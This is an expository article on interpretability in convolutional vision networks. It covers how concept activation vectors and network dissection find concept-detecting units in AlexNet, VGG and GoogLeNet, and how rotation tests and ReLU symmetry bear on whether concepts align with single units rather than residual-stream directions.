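# Concept activation vectors and concept-detecting units in convolutional vision networks without residual connections

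## Plain convolutional networks, residual connections and what "linear concept" means

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into categories by passing them through a series of small learned filters. Training adjusts the filters until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The labels name only the categories, but researchers have also found concepts such as fur, wheels and stripes in trained networks. Sometimes a single filter responds to a concept wherever it appears in an image. In other cases, a concept corresponds to a weighted combination of many filters, or equivalently a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) named one kind of direction the concept activation vector (CAV).

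Much current research on concept directions deals with transformers, the architecture of today's language models, in which every layer adds its output to a running total. Adding vectors is a linear operation, so the running total could plausibly explain why concepts would be directions. The best-known image classifiers of 2012 to 2014 don't keep one, so if concepts are directions in them too, the total can't be the whole explanation.

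*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet. Two deeper networks followed in September 2014. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) presented VGG, and *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet in December 2015, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer in June 2017.

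### One image through VGG

VGG is the easiest of these to follow by hand. Its 16-layer version takes a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, an array of 224×224×3 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter holds a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 27 weights in all, plus a constant called the bias. The layer places the filter over a pixel and its neighbours, multiplies the 27 weights by the 27 numbers underneath, and adds up the products and the bias. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. This sliding weighted sum is the convolution. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. For filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*), with *c* running over the input channels and *u* and *v* over −1, 0 and 1:

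a_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k,c(u, v) · x_c(i+u, j+v))

The results for one filter form a 224×224 grid, its activation map. Stacking the 64 maps gives a 224×224×64 array, and each of the 64 slices is a channel. A "unit" is one channel together with the filter that produces it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) use the word this way in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* when they match units to concepts.

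A filter in the second layer spans all 64 channels, so it has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. From this layer on, each unit combines the outputs of earlier units rather than colours. After every few convolutions, a max-pooling step keeps the largest number in each 2×2 block, which halves the height and width.

| Stage | Convolutional layers | Array after the convolutions | Array after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
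| 1 | 2 | 224×224×64 | 112×112×64 |
| 2 | 2 | 112×112×128 | 56×56×128 |
| 3 | 3 | 56×56×256 | 28×28×256 |
| 4 | 3 | 28×28×512 | 14×14×512 |
| 5 | 3 | 14×14×512 | 7×7×512 |

The last array holds 25,088 numbers. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The first reduces the array to 4,096 numbers, and the second computes another 4,096 from those. The final layer computes 1,000 category scores without a ReLU, so the score for "zebra" is w_zebra · h + b_zebra, a weighted sum of the second layer's 4,096 outputs h plus a constant. Softmax, a fixed formula, turns the scores into probabilities.

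In any network that ends in a linear readout, with or without residual connections, each category has a direction in the last hidden layer by construction, namely its weight vector. Finding a "zebra" direction there is therefore unsurprising. Finding a direction for stripes in the middle of the network is more surprising, because stripes were not a training label and several nonlinear layers still follow.

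A "direction" in a middle layer can be defined at a single position or across the whole layer. The last convolutional layer gives 512 numbers at each position, so a direction there is a list of 512 weights, one per unit. Kim and colleagues instead unroll the whole 14×14×512 array into a vector of 100,352 numbers, so a direction has a separate weight for each unit at each position. A concept is axis-aligned when its direction has only one non-zero weight per position, always on the same unit.

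There is some reason to expect concepts to align with the unit axes in these networks, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and its effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. If two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU returns 1 and 0. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates √2 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so turning the axes back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, applies this point to transformers: ReLU-like functions single out the unit axes inside a layer, but no operation does so in the running total between layers, where concept directions may point anywhere.

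### Replacing, concatenating, adding

In AlexNet and VGG, each layer's output replaces its input, so layer 8 receives only what layer 7 produced. For layer 8 to use an edge that layer 2 found, every layer between them has to pass the information on through its own weights and ReLUs. Unit 17 in one layer has no special correspondence to unit 17 in the next.

GoogLeNet contains modules that run several branches in parallel and concatenate their outputs. The first module, called 3a, receives a 28×28×192 array. One branch applies 64 filters of size 1×1. A second reduces the 192 channels to 96 and then applies 128 filters of size 3×3, and a third reduces them to 16 and then applies 32 filters of size 5×5. The fourth takes maxima over 3×3 neighbourhoods and then applies 32 filters of size 1×1. The concatenated output has 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels, each of which comes from exactly one branch.

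Kaiming He and colleagues list the Inception module among the forerunners of their own design and describe it as a shortcut branch beside a few deeper ones. But even the short branch has learned weights and a ReLU, and the module never adds its input to its output. He and colleagues call networks that simply stack layers "plain". If the term is extended slightly to cover every convolutional network in which no layer adds its input back to its output, it includes GoogLeNet and its successor Inception v3 as well as AlexNet and VGG.

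Concatenation is similar to addition, though, because the next convolution takes weighted sums over all 256 channels, and each sum splits into four parts, one per branch. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the same algebra to show that concatenating the outputs of a transformer's attention heads and multiplying them by one matrix, as in the original transformer paper, is equivalent to having each head separately add a vector to the total. GoogLeNet, however, has no total that carries over from one module to the next.

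ResNet has one, more or less. A ResNet block computes

y = F(x) + x

where F is two or three ordinary convolutional layers and the addition runs element by element, channel by channel. The path that carries x around F is the residual connection, and F only has to learn a change to x. The motive was trainability. He and colleagues found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors on the ImageNet photographs than one of 18 layers (28.54% against 27.94%), even though the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and leave its extra layers idle. With residual connections the error at 34 layers fell to 25.03%.

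Chaining such blocks together gives a running total:

x_L = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + … + F_L(x_L−1)

For the original ResNet the formula is only approximate, because a ReLU follows each addition and some shortcuts must change the number of channels. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) shows that signals can pass directly between any two blocks when the shortcut carries x unchanged and nothing alters the sum afterwards. The first transformer didn't quite meet this condition either. Vaswani and colleagues gave every sub-layer the same output width, 512 numbers, to make the additions possible, but they also normalised each sum. Elhage and colleagues analyse a later design that normalises each layer's input instead and leaves the sum itself unnormalised. They call this sum the residual stream and remark that a completely linear one is very unusual, since even ResNets have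 nonlinear functions on or at the entrance to theirs. ResNet therefore shares the addition with transformers and a ReLU that acts on each unit separately with plain networks, so it doesn't represent either well.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a concept "linear" may be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the concept is *readable*, meaning that there are weights w and a constant b for which w · a + b is positive when the activations a come from an image with the concept and negative otherwise. To look for w and b, researchers train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on a layer's activations while keeping the network fixed. Only the probe's accuracy on new images is good evidence that the concept is readable, because in a space of 100,352 dimensions a flat boundary can split any 100,353 training points in general position into any two groups.

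A concept is *steerable* if moving the activations along its direction changes the output as the concept itself would. For example, adding the "stripes" vector to the activations of a horse and running the remaining layers should raise the zebra score. Adding the vector always changes the probe's reading, because v · (a + αv) = v · a + α‖v‖². *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this relation to connect definitions based on measuring a concept with those based on intervening on it. But the later layers may respond differently from the probe, or not at all.

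Concepts are *composable* if their vectors add and subtract meaningfully. Changing an object from plain to striped should then shift the activations by about the same vector whether the object is a horse or a shirt. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) similarly defines a concept direction using pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept. It treats the idea that the whole representation is a sum of such vectors as a further claim.

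A made-up layer with two units shows that the claims are distinct. In this layer, a plain horse gives the activations (0, 0), a striped horse (1, 3), a plain shirt (0, 5) and a striped shirt (1, 2). Stripes can be read perfectly from the first unit. But adding the stripes vector taken from the horses, (1, 3), to the plain shirt gives (1, 8), which is far from the striped shirt. If the output depends only on the second unit, raising the first does not change it, so stripes can be read from the first unit but not steered with it. The reverse is also possible, for example if a third unit stays at zero for every real photograph but has a large weight in the zebra score. Raising that unit by hand would raise the score just as stripes would, although no probe could read stripes from it.

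The linear representation hypothesis, roughly that networks represent concepts as directions, is also ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Claims that a concept can be read linearly from a layer remain true under any invertible linear remixing of the layer's units, but claims about single units may not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a strong version, in which linear features are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version, in which they are the best description of only some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists progressively stronger properties that a "linear direction" might have and notes that having some of them is often enough for steering.

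It therefore matters which claim each experiment on plain networks tested. Network dissection compares single units with labelled image regions, so it tests a strict form of readability, in which a concept must be readable from one unit. The CAV method first tests readability by training a linear classifier, which supplies the concept's vector. It then measures the slope of a category score along that vector, which bears on steering. Neither method tests whether concepts compose.

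### What the running total could explain

There is a decent argument that residual addition should produce concept directions. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) describes the benefit of a residual connection as giving later layers both the block's input and its output, to mix or ignore as needed. Strictly, later layers receive the sum of the two. They can separate the input from the output only if the two lie along different directions, so a network that has to pass many signals through one sum should benefit from giving each its own direction. Elhage and colleagues likewise argue that transformer layers can store different information in different subspaces, where it persists until some layer deletes it. A direction written early can then keep its meaning many layers later. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which follows concepts through transformer layers, cites this architecture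 as the reason it is natural to track their geometry layer by layer.

If that argument fully explains why concept directions exist, plain networks should have none outside their final layers, and if it is only a partial explanation, they should have fewer or worse ones.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive structure of residual connections guarantees nothing about steering. The note accepts that a late activation in a transformer is a sum of all earlier contributions, each with weight 1. But a network without residual connections fits the same formula, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. In both cases, adding a vector at one layer changes everything computed afterwards nonlinearly. I find this convincing as an argument about guarantees.

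However, according to the same note, residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow, and additive interventions may work better for that reason.

One plain network with good concept directions would show that residual addition is not necessary for them, but addition could still make such directions more common, more accurate or more stable from layer to layer. Other causes, such as the linear readout at the end of the network or the course of training, could produce the same directions on their own. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives exact solutions for the course of training in a minimal linear network.

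Measuring how residual connections affect concept directions requires networks that differ in little else. AlexNet and ResNet are unsuitable because they also differ in depth, width and accuracy. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (He et al.) provides much better pairs, built to compare error rates, of plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters. At 34 layers, however, the residual network is clearly more accurate, so any difference in its concept directions might come from better training. The 18-layer pair avoids most of that problem, with error rates of 27.94% without residual connections and 27.88% with them.

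## Network dissection: finding single units that detect concepts

Comparing plain and residual networks in this way requires a way to count the concepts in a layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides one, and Zhou and colleagues described it at greater length and ran more experiments with it. The method treats each unit as a program for outlining one kind of thing in photographs and compares its outlines with ones that people have drawn.

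### From activation map to label

The human outlines come from Broden (the "broadly and densely labeled dataset"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These numbers add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.) Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole photograph. A colour appears in 59,250 images on average and a scene in only 38, and every concept appears in at least ten.

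The network needs no further training. Researchers run the Broden images through it, record every unit's activation maps, and do the following for each unit *k*:

1. Find the value T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. In a layer with 14×14 positions, that is about one position per image on average, though a selective unit will exceed T_k at many positions in a few images and nowhere in the rest.
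2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the photograph's label mask. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels form the unit's mask, M_k.
4. For every concept *c* with mask L_c, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two masks share divided by the area that they cover together:

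IoU_k,c = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the value exceeds 0.04.

Both sums in step 4 run over all images in the dataset except those with no label in the concept's category, since nobody checked those images for the concept. A unit that also fires on photographs without lamps therefore has a larger denominator and a lower score for "lamp".

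A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of distinct concepts among its units' labels. If 25 units match "bus", they add one to the count.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,200 pixels in total, the lamp mask covers 10,000, and the two share 600. Together they cover 1,200 + 10,000 − 600 = 10,600 pixels, so the IoU is 600/10,600 = 0.057. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though it misses 94% of the lamp area and half of its own mask falls outside the lamps.

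Part of the low score comes from the procedure. The 0.5% threshold fixes the size of the unit's mask in advance, so even if all 1,200 pixels in the mask lay on lamps, the IoU would be only 1,200/10,000 = 0.12. A unit that fires on 0.5% of the pixels cannot exceed the 0.04 cut-off for any concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, since 0.5/12.5 = 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is still well above chance. A unit that fired on a random 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off, and would reach that only for a concept that covered every pixel. A few units could still pass by chance, because each is compared with 1,197 concepts and some concepts have only ten images. But a unit above the cut-off generally fires on its concept much more than a random unit would. It may not fire every time the concept is present, and it may also fire on many other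 things.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the seven units that Zhou and colleagues had matched to "bus" in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network. They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the network, 300 of them from three bus categories. Two of the units had an IoU of 0.15. Of the 100 photographs that activated each of these two most, 45 showed buses for one and 53 for the other. For the two units with an IoU of 0.04, the counts were 12 and 8.

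Gale and colleagues conclude that such units don't deserve the name "object detector", which is fair if a detector has to be right most of the time. Yet a random sample of 100 photographs would contain, on average, only 0.3 from the bus categories, so even the weakest unit does about 27 times better than chance. Some of the apparent errors may also be photographs that show a bus but have another label, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one category. The evidence for detection is weaker in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Its best "bus" unit had an IoU of 0.11, and none of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly came from a bus category.

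The number of detectors in a layer depends heavily on the IoU cut-off. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) dissected the last layer of an 18-layer residual network and found that the best IoU per unit averaged 0.05, just above the cut-off. According to Zhou and colleagues, changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing layers than for estimating how many concepts a layer represents.

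The choice of 0.5% in step 1 also affects which concepts units match. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% for one layer of AlexNet, and more units matched general concepts such as colours at the looser settings. One unit that matched paintings at 0.5% and another that matched horses both matched "brown" best when the threshold was loose, so "horse" is a good description of only the second unit's strongest responses.

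### AlexNet layer by layer

Zhou and colleagues asked people to evaluate the labels produced by network dissection. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as kitchen and coast. For an earlier project, three people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and written phrases describing what the patches had in common. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked these phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they found its phrase valid. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 images with the relevant patches highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them, without knowing whether the phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

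| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human phrases accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
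| Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In conv1, the first convolutional layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable units detect colours or textures. In conv5, the last convolutional layer, only 35 of the 194 interpretable units do, while 114 detect objects. The share of colour and texture units falls most between conv2 and conv3, from 78% to 44%.

Among interpretable units, raters accepted the dissection label for 37% in conv1 and 71% in conv5. Among all units, they accepted it for about 22% in conv1 and about 54% of the 256 in conv5.

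Network dissection is weakest at labeling textures. In conv5, raters accepted 39% of the dissection labels for texture units but 96% of the human phrases for them. This may be because Broden's texture labels cover whole photographs, so they can't show whether a unit responds to the textured part. Other disagreements between human descriptions and dissection labels are milder. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while its best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

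Raters who see only the images that activate a unit most strongly cannot notice that a label is too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary unit that fires for pets. Given photographs of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires for the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three, but IoU separates the labels because "pet" scores 3/3 and "animal" only 3/6. The paper also tests real units in vision and language models by taking their correct labels and randomly extending them to inputs that don't fit. The share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label never fell, whereas IoU fell for 99.8% of the units. The 71% may therefore include some labels that are too general, although the method that chose those labels penalises generality.

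### When detectors appear, and for which tasks

Zhou and colleagues also counted detectors in conv5 at many points during training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 iterations. Each iteration uses 256 photographs, so the network had processed about 2.56 million photographs by then, roughly one pass through Places205. The baseline network's training ended at 300,000 iterations, but they followed the count up to 3,000,000.

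Some conv5 units switched concepts during training, one from roads to cars and another from roads to airplanes, but units did not first become texture detectors and then object detectors. A unit for snowy mountains already matched them at iteration 2,446. Three more runs from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors, whereas training methods had more effect. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, considerably reduced the total number of detectors.

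The training task affects the number and kind of detectors. AlexNet has more unique detectors after training on scenes than after training on ImageNet, even though most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are objects and the scene labels don't name objects. Bau and colleagues point out that a scene consists of several objects, so a network trained to recognise scenes may benefit from detecting many of them.

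In self-supervised training, the labels come from the data rather than from people. A network might learn to colour a grey photograph, put shuffled pieces back in order or predict the sound that goes with a video frame. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 such networks, all but one based on AlexNet. The networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network that coloured grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. The network that predicted sounds had some detectors for objects and parts, perhaps because people and cars make characteristic noises. These results fit the hypothesis that units come to detect whatever concepts the task requires.

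Fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on a new task, allows a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, which has 365 scene categories. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two others switched from dogs to horses and to cows, which are common in scene categories such as "pasture". For all but 8 of the 117 units that changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object. The task evidently influences which concepts units match, but mostly by modifying existing responses. Fine-tuning a Places365 network on ImageNet gave nearly the same result, with 135 units keeping their concept.

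### Wider layers and VGG-16

The number of units could also limit the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard AlexNet's, but it had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. A shortage of suitable concepts in Broden could also explain why so few were added.

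The wide network also differs from the standard AlexNet in having no hidden fully connected layers. It averages each conv5 unit's activation over all positions and computes the category scores linearly from the 768 averages, whereas the standard AlexNet has two nonlinear layers in between. This linear readout might itself encourage units to match concepts, and comparing the two networks can't separate its effect from that of width.

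Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They replaced Broden's human-annotated masks with those of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. They also changed the threshold in step 1 from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. Two layers earlier, units in conv5_1 matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. As in AlexNet, object detectors are most common at the end of the convolutional layers.

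The VGG-16 figures are not comparable with the earlier AlexNet counts because the looser threshold changes which concepts can pass and the segmentation model makes mistakes. The model's average IoU for objects is only 23.4%.

None of the 51 object classes was a training label. The network's categories include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but no "airplane", yet unit 150 in conv5_3 responds to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. In 2020 Bau and colleagues also tested this unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane categories. A single threshold on the unit's highest activation separated airplane images from other images with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 85.6%.

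Much of unit 150's apparent advantage over the bus units may come from the measure used. Suppose the unit correctly classified 85.6% of the airplanes and 85.6% of the other images. With 998 other categories in ImageNet, airplanes would still make up only about 1% of the photographs that activate it above the threshold. Unit 150 provides a lot of information about airplanes, but it would also raise many false alarms. Testing whether the network uses that information requires switching units off.

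### Concepts without a label

Later methods showed that more units respond to something describable than Broden's vocabulary could capture, but that fewer of them respond to only one thing than the 2017 results suggested.

Zhou and colleagues knew that Broden lacks labels for some of the concepts that units detect. A unit that responds to the corners of rooms has no match in Broden, and a unit for the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair". The count of concept detectors is too low because it leaves out such units.

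A poor vocabulary can also produce false matches. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use a segmentation model that draws masks for any concept the user types in. They tested it on residual networks, but the vocabulary problem affects plain networks as well. One unit in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows. The standard dataset has no label for these, so the best matches were "trade name" and "brand name", and the IoU rose once they added the missing concepts. In a classifier trained only on bird species, they compared units with labelled photographs of everyday scenes and found a match for "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off. A high IoU shows that a unit's responses coincide with a concept in the test photographs, but not that the network learned the concept.

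*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* does away with the fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a program that writes a free description of each unit. It starts from the 15 images that activate the unit most, with the active regions E marked, and searches for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

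The first term is high if people would probably describe these regions with d. The second term lowers the score of phrases that people would use for any unit. Both probabilities come from models trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units, including units in AlexNet.

For the comparison on AlexNet, MILAN was trained without data from that network. Its descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 0.37 on one trained on scenes, against 0.24 and 0.21 for network dissection. Some of this gap reflects style, since MILAN learned from human phrases and network dissection can only give single labels. But MILAN also described behaviour that no Broden concept covers, such as responding to splashes of water or to grass near animals.

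### Units with several concepts

Network dissection gives a unit one label even if the unit responds to several things. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas addressed this in 2020 with compositional explanations. According to *CoSy* (2024), their method starts from single concepts and joins them with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the formulas with the highest IoU at each step. A unit might receive the label "dog OR cat". In the 18-layer residual network of La Rosa and colleagues, formulas of up to three concepts raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08. This gain is less impressive than it seems because longer formulas tend to raise the IoU anyway.

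The search for formulas is also imperfect, because there are too many to try them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula. Where concepts overlap, 10 to 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best match.

More importantly, all these methods look only at a unit's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula for each range. Different ranges of one unit's activations matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the strongest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues note that such judgements are subjective.

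The weakest activations may also not represent any specific concept. La Rosa and colleagues found that units in untrained networks receive labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search returns when activations are random. In the trained network, 93% of the weakest activation ranges had such labels. A loose threshold therefore adds noise as well as extra concepts.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a method that explains units with weights instead of logic. Its explanations have the form "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which can express that a unit responds more strongly to dogs than to cats. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that these methods have all lacked a rigorous theory of when to trust their results.

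Recent work tries to make labels more specific and to avoid the need for labelled images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) show a vision-language model both the images that activate a unit and similar images that do not. A unit that fires for taxis but not for other cars should then get the label "taxi". This addresses the problem that Oikarinen and colleagues identified with judging labels by strong activations alone. *LINE* (2026) refines its labels in a loop, using a language model and an image generator, and needs no training. Its reliance on generated images may introduce a different bias. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations based on such images favour labels that are too specific, because the prompts list only some of the concepts in each picture. Units that detect several concepts also remain difficult for *LINE*, since its search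 may follow only one.

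## Single units or combinations of units: rotation tests and Net2Vec

Network dissection looks for concepts only in individual units. Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that individual units are no more meaningful than combinations of units. The usual way to find out what unit i responds to is to collect the images that activate it most. These are the images x with the largest φ(x) · e_i, where φ(x) is the layer's list of activations for x and e_i is a vector with a 1 for unit i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random vector v, which mixes all the units, and collected the images with the largest φ(x) · v.

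They tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on AlexNet. In the MNIST network, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the images for random directions seemed as closely related as those for units. They concluded that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

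The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of rows of images that the researchers judged by eye, without counting how many rows made sense. Top images are also weak evidence about the rest of a direction's range, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if photographs of sailing boats form a tight cluster in activation space, any direction that points towards the cluster will have sailing boats among its top images, even if its values for all other photographs are noise.

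### Rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer

Bau and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with a count of unique detectors. A new set of axes should match about as many concepts as the old one if most directions correspond to concepts, but fewer if training aligns concepts with units.

Bau et al. multiplied the activations of the 256 conv5 units at each position, in an AlexNet trained on Places205, by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the activation space. To draw Q uniformly from all rotations, they filled a 256×256 matrix with random normal numbers and then made its columns perpendicular and of length one. Each coordinate of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 256 units, and network dissection can treat it as a unit.

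The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations reduced the number gradually. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The number dropped in both networks, but more in the Places365 network, which started with more detectors.

For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues also compared the best original unit with the best coordinate of the rotated layer. The original unit usually had the higher IoU. For "head", the rotated coordinate's top images looked highly consistent, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original unit's. The 2013 test may have come out differently because it judged directions by their top images, and a direction like this one would easily pass.

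None of this means that the rotation destroyed information. For any linear probe with weights w and constant b,

(Qw) · (Qa) + b = w · a + b

because a rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. A probe with weights Qw therefore gives exactly the same answers on the rotated layer as the old probe gave on the original.

The rotation only changes how many coordinates the weights involve. If a concept was originally represented by one unit, w had a single non-zero entry. After the rotation, Qw has about 256 non-zero entries, typically 1/√256 = 1/16 in size. Network dissection examines one coordinate at a time, so it no longer finds the concept. The 80% drop is evidence that concepts align with the unit axes in AlexNet. It can't show whether AlexNet represents concepts linearly, because the rotation doesn't change that.

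The layers above can also compensate for the rotation. The first fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, so replacing W with WQᵀ cancels the rotation exactly. Zhou and colleagues checked that training can find such a solution. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% on Places365, froze everything up to the pooled output of conv5, and retrained the three fully connected layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

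### ReLU and batch normalisation

ReLU may explain why training aligns concepts with units even if the upper layers work equally well with rotated units. A rotation before a ReLU is harder to undo than one after it. The rotation in AlexNet came after the ReLU of conv5, so the next operation that mattered was a weighted sum, whose weights can compensate for any rotation.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices A can pass through a ReLU, in the sense that some matrix B after the ReLU has the same effect as A before it:

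ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z

The only solutions are matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. One can therefore reorder and rescale a network's units without changing what it computes, but one cannot mix them freely. When an architecture singles out axes in this way, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls them a privileged basis, and it mentions the units of convolutional networks as an example.

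Godfrey and colleagues tested the algebra on a small, plain five-layer network trained to sort tiny photographs into ten categories. They inserted a random matrix just before one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The later layers recovered much better when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the units than when it rotated them. In the experiments in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), random rotations increased the error about as much as replacing the trained early layers with random ones.

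ReLU makes the unit axes matter to the network, but that alone doesn't align human concepts with them. Godfrey and colleagues tested the alignment more directly by dissecting residual networks with and without a ReLU after the addition. In a standard 50-layer ResNet, which has this ReLU, the share of units matching a concept fell as they rotated the axes. The share did not fall in a modified version or in a newer network called ConvNeXt, neither of which has a nonlinear function on the block's output. ReLU therefore seems to be a large part of the reason concepts align with units. Every convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet has a ReLU on its output, so one would expect to find units that match concepts in these plain networks.

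The alignment varies between networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one plain network to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, and it fell by even less when the connection could apply any linear map. If both networks had contained the same units in a different order, reordering would have been enough to avoid the loss. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* also finds that units from separate training runs don't line up.

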